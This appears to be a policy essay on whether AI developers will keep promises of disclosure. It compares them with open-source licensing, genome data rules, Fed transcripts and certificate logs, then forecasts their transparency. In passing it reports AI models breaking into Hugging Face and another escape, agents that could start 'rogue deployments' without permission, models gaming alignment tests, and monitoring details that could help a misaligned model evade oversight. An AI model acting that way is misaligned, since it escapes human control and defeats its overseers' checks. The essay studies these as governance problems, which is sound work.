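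Scattered copyright also blocks changes that might be improvements. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which writes the GPL, published version 3 and began moving its own programs to it. The foundation could do this because contributors sign their copyright over to it, as the kernel developer Alan Cox (2007) explained on the Linux mailing list. The Linux kernel, whose copyright is scattered among its contributors, is still on version 2. In return for the copyright, the foundation promises contributors that it will keep their code free, so an organisation that holds all the rights can still bind itself by contract. Companies' contributor agreements seldom include such a promise.

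Even the GPL has a gap, because the duty to share changes begins only when someone distributes the software. A cloud company can therefore run a modified kernel on its own servers and keep its changes secret.

AI developers that release weights bind themselves less than the Linux developers did. They usually train each flagship model themselves, and people who built products on earlier models own no part of the new one. Releasing a model's weights therefore gives nobody a veto over what the developer does with its successor.

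### The Bermuda rules

Before the Human Genome Project, "a successful investigator held onto their own data as long as they could", the geneticist David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda to agree on a different approach. The biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston had been releasing data daily from their work on a nematode worm and proposed doing the same for the human genome. Laboratories would automatically post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

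*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from transcripts, notes and interviews. The official reports describe a unanimous vote, but Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had really supported the rules. He thought laboratories needed more than 24 hours to check whether their machines were working properly.

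The scientists' show of hands was not binding, and most of those present had no authority to commit their governments. The rules gained force through grants from Britain's Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made the rules a condition of its grants in 1996, and that April the NIH attached a looser version to its own, requiring release "as rapidly as possible".

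Laboratories followed the intent of the rules much better than their exact terms. In 1997 some released data only every three months because of technical problems, and similar problems continued into 1998. Even among the NIH's grantees, only a few managed daily release. Still, most of them published their data far sooner than a journal article would have appeared, and sooner than the six months American funders had allowed since 1992.

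Other countries gave way under pressure. German scientists could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and Germany had promised a group of its drug and chemical companies private access for three months after that. In March 1997 American officials warned in a letter that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the project. By early 1998 Germany had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy, although its other genome laboratories kept it until 2004. Japanese laboratories could take up to six months to release finished sequence, partly because a government agency checked it first. After a similar letter, Japan's leading sequencer got permission to follow the Bermuda rules under what he called a "non-written agreement".

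The rules also became part of routine sequencing work. Laboratories needed one another's data to avoid duplicating work, and they used a shared index to announce which regions they planned to sequence. From 1997 a laboratory could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. A laboratory that hoarded its data would therefore have lost its claim to future work, even if no funder cancelled its grant.

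The funders could have dropped the daily release policy at any time, but nobody could take back the sequences already made public, which were then much harder to patent. American inventors had a year after publication to apply, while most other countries allowed no grace period. The policy faced a serious threat in 1998, when Celera's launch led Congress to ask whether the public project was still necessary. The project's leaders answered that Celera would restrict its data and they would not. Openness had become their best argument for continued funding, so they had a strong reason to maintain it.

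### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years, but it did not volunteer to. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman who had attacked the Fed's secrecy for years, was pressing its chairman, Alan Greenspan, for more disclosure. That October most members learned that the archives held typed copies of 17 years of meetings. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

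Gonzalez had wanted videotapes released within 60 days. Several committee members thought a three-year delay for transcripts would be enough. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) reports that Greenspan and others chose five years because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against a freedom of information request. Because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once, the public sometimes waits six years.

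Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned that publishing the record of its policy meetings would reduce it to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economists could test this because committee members spoke freely before November 1993 and knew afterwards that the public would eventually read their words. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

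In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings under Greenspan into topics. After the change, meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth and more numbers. The economy was also changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison might mislead, and they instead compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them more.

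Publicity seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more conformist. In the first part of each meeting, when members present their prepared views of the economy, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics. In the second part, when members respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues infer from this that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss of candour, but it measures influence on the discussion, not whether the committee set better interest rates.

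Openness therefore had a real drawback, even with a five-year delay, and the Fed may now become less open to avoid part of it. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, has argued that members hedge when they are recorded. He would record only the final round, in which they explain their votes, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). The Bank of England adopted a similar arrangement after he reviewed its practices in 2014. In June he told reporters that he expected to finish a review covering transcripts and minutes by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). By November he was already revealing far less than his predecessors, according to a New York Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026).

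Warsh was out of office in 2023, when he gave the interview that Reuters quotes, so gaining power doesn't explain his view of transcripts. His view also has respectable support in the research on conformity.

His proposal exposes a weakness of timed release, since a duty to publish a record doesn't oblige anyone to make one. The committee adopted the transcript policy itself and can change it. Until 1976 it wrote a detailed memorandum of each meeting and released it after five years, but it stopped writing the memorandum after a law student sued for faster access and won in court. Existing recordings are harder to get rid of because they are government records.

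### Certificates that fail if they are secret

Browsers enforce one kind of disclosure automatically. A bank's website shows each visitor's browser a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google's sites. Someone then used it to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks and had not told the public.

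Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. A visitor's browser looks for the receipts and refuses a normal connection if they are missing.

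The operator of a log can't quietly rewrite it. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final fingerprint, which outsiders have already saved. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 fingerprints, because 2<sup>30</sup> is roughly a billion.

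Chrome began requiring receipts for all new public certificates in April 2018. Safari followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's own domain without permission. After more failings emerged, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

If a certificate authority keeps a certificate secret, the certificate is useless to customers, so the authority loses the whole value of its product. That loss is the penalty P in the condition for keeping a promise, P + dR ≥ G. Unlike the fines for unreported drug trials, it doesn't depend on an official deciding to impose it.

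The makers of the main browsers imposed the requirement, though, so the authorities did not bind themselves. The browser makers could also agree to drop it. Automatic enforcement also works only for facts that software can check. An app store or cloud host could refuse to carry an AI model that lacked a published safety report, but its software couldn't easily tell an honest report from an evasive one.

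### Charters and trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual corporate structures that do little to protect disclosure, although their founders presented them as protection for a public mission.

OpenAI can rewrite its 2018 charter, a statement of principles in which it expected to publish less of its research but share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. The non-profit's original certificate of incorporation, a legal document, included an open-source aim, but OpenAI could amend that too, and it later dropped the aim.

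Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's business by appointing and removing its directors. The business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, changing its certificate of incorporation normally takes a vote of both the board and the shareholders, so the foundation can block a change through the directors it chooses. OpenAI also agreed to notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. These terms cover who controls the company and how it handles safety, but they don't oblige it to publish anything in particular.

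Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) quotes its certificate, which gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite that purpose to justify either publishing a model's flaws or keeping them secret.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's board. According to Anthropic, the trust also advises the company, and its members have no financial stake in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change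 without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time because the company expected to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

That rising threshold addresses time inconsistency directly, since it makes the arrangement harder to abandon as the temptation to do so grows. But it protects the trust's power to choose directors, not its role in reviewing redacted Risk Reports. That role comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic has revised many times. A board that sincerely believed secrecy was safer could cut the company's disclosures without breaching the trust's terms.

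Either company could bind itself further with little legal difficulty. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. The company's certificate of incorporation can require that report to be public, and could also list what the company will disclose about each model. Removing the list would take a shareholder vote, although at Anthropic the founders would hold just over half of the votes on most matters. Enforcement would be weaker than for Linux, where each contributor to the kernel can defend the copyright in their own code, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the public purpose.

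### When a promise ought to change

An organisation that can't change its promise of openness also can't respond when publishing turns out to be dangerous. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a sample of a person's DNA could work out whether that person had taken part in a genetic study, even if the study had published only group averages. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust quickly removed such averages from public websites. In 2018 the NIH reassessed the risk and made most of them public again. A rule that forced the funders to keep everything online would have exposed participants who had expected privacy. The danger is greater with model weights, because a developer that discovers a harmful ability after release can't repair or recall the copies people have already downloaded.

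Delaying disclosure can reduce the conflict between commitment and caution. In the worked example, disclosure costs the leader 20, and breaking its promise saves it 16 per period. If waiting a few years halved the cost to 10, the leader would choose to disclose in 60% of cases even without a promise, so breaking the promise would save it only 4. That is slightly less than the 4.5 it would lose in reputation, so it would keep its promise without any legal penalty. But old information may also matter less to the public. If the delay halved both the cost and b, the value of a good opinion, breaking the promise would save 8, and the leader would break it.

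Delayed publication works for secrets that lose their value, such as a central bank's view of next month's economy or the training recipe of an outdated model, but not for instructions for making a pathogen, which may be just as dangerous in five years.

For those, an organisation can disclose to a trusted body instead of the public. In 1961 the Fed gave a congressional committee its minutes for the previous year on condition that they stayed private. The committee had two experts write a 74-page digest, and someone leaked part of it to the press. Todd reports that when Congress asked for the next three years of minutes in 1964, the Fed refused, but it deposited all its minutes from before 1961 in the National Archives. Even if a body keeps its secrets better, the public must take its word for what it saw. It can also lose access, as the British testers briefly did.

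An organisation that must give a public reason for every change can still adapt, but it can't do so quietly. California already requires this of large AI developers when they significantly change their safety frameworks. An organisation could go further by announcing any weakening of its commitments months in advance and applying it only to future models or records. In an emergency, it could still withhold something dangerous immediately, if it explained why soon afterwards and let an outside body check the explanation.

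Advance notice helps only if the people who receive it can do something about the change. Facebook's users had notice and a vote, but turnout was always too low for the result to bind the company.

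## What should we expect of AI developers as their revenue and lead grow?

As the leading AI developers earn more and pull further ahead, they will probably publish less about how they build their models. They will probably publish about as much as they do now about the safety of the models they sell. They will probably say very little about the models they keep for their own use, because few existing promises or laws require them to disclose anything about those models.

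### The models outsiders don't see

Most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a model. The 2023 White House pledge covers only public releases. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's and New York's laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company therefore owes the public a safety report only once an outsider gets the model. But staff at the leading companies now use stronger models for research and coding than the ones their companies sell.

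Outsiders may hear about such a model only after its developer has started using it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The public learned afterwards that Anthropic had tested the model's alignment for 24 hours and then let staff use it widely during the later stages of its development.

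The main rules and pledges require very different disclosures about internal use:

| Rule or pledge | What a developer discloses about internal use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | Nothing | Nobody |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | How its safety framework deals with internal risks | The public |
| The same two laws | Summaries of its risk assessments, normally every quarter, and critical incidents | State officials |
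| EU AI Act and code of practice | Its safety framework and serious incidents, with a detailed report only once the model is on the market | The EU's AI Office, with some public summaries |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A Risk Report every three to six months that includes internal models adding significant risk | The public, with redactions |

The state officials who receive the quarterly summaries can't easily check them. Kwon and Casper found that neither state's law gives officials the underlying test data or an independent way to verify a company's account. Both laws also mention models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, without defining that term.

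Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, then spend February retraining it slightly every day and connecting it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable, even though no single change had seemed significant.

A widening gap between internal and public models would hide how fast a company was progressing. Suppose its best internal model is g months ahead of its best public one, and some measure of ability doubles every d months. The internal model then scores 2<sup>g/d</sup> times as high. If the gap is four months and ability doubles every eight, the internal model scores about 1.4 times as high. If ability starts doubling every two months, the same gap makes the score four times as high. The company could keep to its usual release schedule while outsiders learned less and less from its system cards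 about what the company could do.

The gap would also hide the conditions under which a company uses its models. Kwon and Casper note that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the tests companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how they use the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI, for example, has said it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

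An internal model may write code or training data for its successor, so a fault in the first model could carry over to the second. Outsiders who later read the successor's system card might not know where to look for the fault.

A company risks little by staying silent about an internal model, because the public may not know the model exists. There are no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers testing it.

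The outside evaluator METR has had the best access to these models so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before answering, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

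The companies had no right to veto METR's report, but they could redact their private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither central nor solidly defensible, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned a good deal about the industry's risks but not which company managed them worst.

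### Is AI different from the earlier cases?

Disclosure may last better in AI than it has elsewhere, because there are fewer companies to watch. A regulator would need to monitor perhaps half a dozen leading developers, while the officials who enforce US drug trial rules deal with thousands of companies and researchers.

Many governments also want the information. Ministers often resist opening their own files, but they too lack inside information about AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

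Some of the companies' employees are worried too. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, which describes Anthropic staff asking whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. Companies compete hard for researchers, so they have a reason to keep promises that researchers care about. But staff influence has limits. Sun writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make others more cautious.

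Safety reports also give rivals little help, though some details would be dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing a company's monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model evade it. Withholding such details is therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than Facebook's decision to end its user votes, unless the company also refuses to show them to a trusted body.

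However, AI developers have much more money at stake. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Elastic and Redis closed their code to protect businesses worth a tiny fraction of that. If a disclosure could shorten a company's lead by months, the saving from breaking a promise (G in the condition for keeping one) may be very large.

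AI also changes faster than the institutions meant to oversee it. If AI rules took as long to come into force as Britain's freedom of information law did, they could end up governing models that nobody uses any more.

The most serious difference is that outsiders often can't check what they are told, whereas a buyer can count the apples in Grossman's box. In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. By then the model scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that survey.

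Overall, these differences favour disclosure to governments and testers more than disclosure to the public. Officials who want information for their own use may be satisfied with confidential reports, which companies will usually prefer to provide.

### Evidence first, or auditors first?

Amodei has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" to check that AI companies follow their safety commitments, and Elon Musk wants developers to test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports. Anthropic and OpenAI are already expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

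In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check, and that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. A model may do well on alignment tests simply because its training taught it to game them.

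Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents. Scientists who gain little from faster AI development could help set standards. Readers could also judge an evaluator's work for themselves, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

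That last benefit matters because evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent critic of Anthropic, says that many safety groups privately agreed with a public statement against the company but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. He didn't name them, so the claim is hard to check, but METR's account of its own compromises makes it plausible.

Cotra concedes that companies will need some redactions, and that METR left its own prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face break-in. A harder problem is that a company expecting bad findings may not look for them. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A confidential audit might therefore find problems that a public investigation would miss.

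They suggest combining a public summary with a fuller private report, at least every 90 days. Their priorities for disclosure are:

- which worrying behaviours a company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

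These answers would reveal much of what the gap now hides while giving competitors little to copy. Officials would still need access to the models to check the answers.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, and everyone could see almost anything that any one AI researcher could see. This would largely eliminate technical leads, so the companies and countries in front would have the most to lose by agreeing.

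### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and may call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

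The AI companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without that oversight, their proposed body would differ from FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises and which most brokerage firms must join under American law. The companies have not yet explained how the body would punish a member that broke the rules.

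Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the proposed industry standards body. Meta was not part of the reported talks, and a company in its position might fear rules written by its strongest competitors. Common standards could still help sustain disclosure, because they would bind each member's rivals too. But standards for pre-release testing would not cover models that a company never releases.

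The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would cover those models by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge it the strongest of the three bills they compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. However, it has not passed, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. California may move sooner. A report commissioned by its governor recommends independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January 2027.

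### Forecasts

These forecasts assume that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI remain the leaders and that their revenue keeps growing.

| Kind of disclosure | Forecast | Measure and date | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power | The three leaders together will earn less than 10% of the Transparency Index's points for computing power, and will describe their data only in general terms | The next edition of the index, or the same questions applied to company documents on 31 December 2027 | Well supported |
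| Model weights | None of the three will offer the weights of its best public model | Whether anyone can download them on 31 December 2027 | Well supported |
| System cards | All three will publish a safety report by the launch day of every new flagship model | Publication and launch dates during 2027, checked on 31 December | Well supported |
| Incident reports | Most of the incidents that the three publish will have affected outside systems | A count of incidents published during 2027, checked on 31 December | Weakly supported |
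| Access for outside evaluators | At least three of the four companies in METR's pilot will join a second assessment and keep the right to redact | A published report by 30 June 2027 | Weakly supported |
| Claims about progress | Anthropic will give investors a new figure for Claude's share of its work, without the data needed to check it | Its first annual report, by 31 March 2027 | Weakly supported |

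The leaders earned only 4% of the points for disclosing computing power in 2025, and such figures become more useful to rivals as models become more valuable. Releasing weights would give away even more. Developers are unlikely to stay completely silent about training data, because a European rule requires summaries of it. The forecast applies only to developers that keep their lead, since one that fell behind might change its policy.

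Meta is harder to predict because it changed course several times in 2026. Its best downloadable model will probably still trail its best closed one at the end of 2027, but this forecast is weakly supported.

Companies already publish most of their safety reports, and California now fines developers that publish them late. A federal law overriding the state's rules could remove that pressure. However, Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills before Congress would override stronger state laws.

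The forecast about incidents assumes that a company discloses bad news more readily when someone else could reveal it. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems in July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. But OpenAI also disclosed another escape in September and paused training, which suggests that companies may report failures even when they have more choice. California's anonymised yearly summaries, which start on 1 January 2027 according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), will offer a second test. If they include many incidents that the public had never heard of, companies have been telling officials about incidents that they don't disclose publicly.

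METR tentatively planned its second assessment for late 2026. A company that took part in the first would look bad if people noticed it had skipped the second, but the dispute at OpenAI shows how quickly relations with an evaluator can become difficult. Published audits should become more common after 1 January 2028, when Illinois will require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

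Claims about progress are the hardest to forecast because audiences react to them differently. Investors like to hear that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But Hashim and colleagues say that a report of how much AI had sped up the company's work increased fears of an imminent catastrophe, and more members of Congress are calling for bans on AI that improves itself. Anthropic may therefore stop giving such figures, or change how it calculates them, just as they become most informative.
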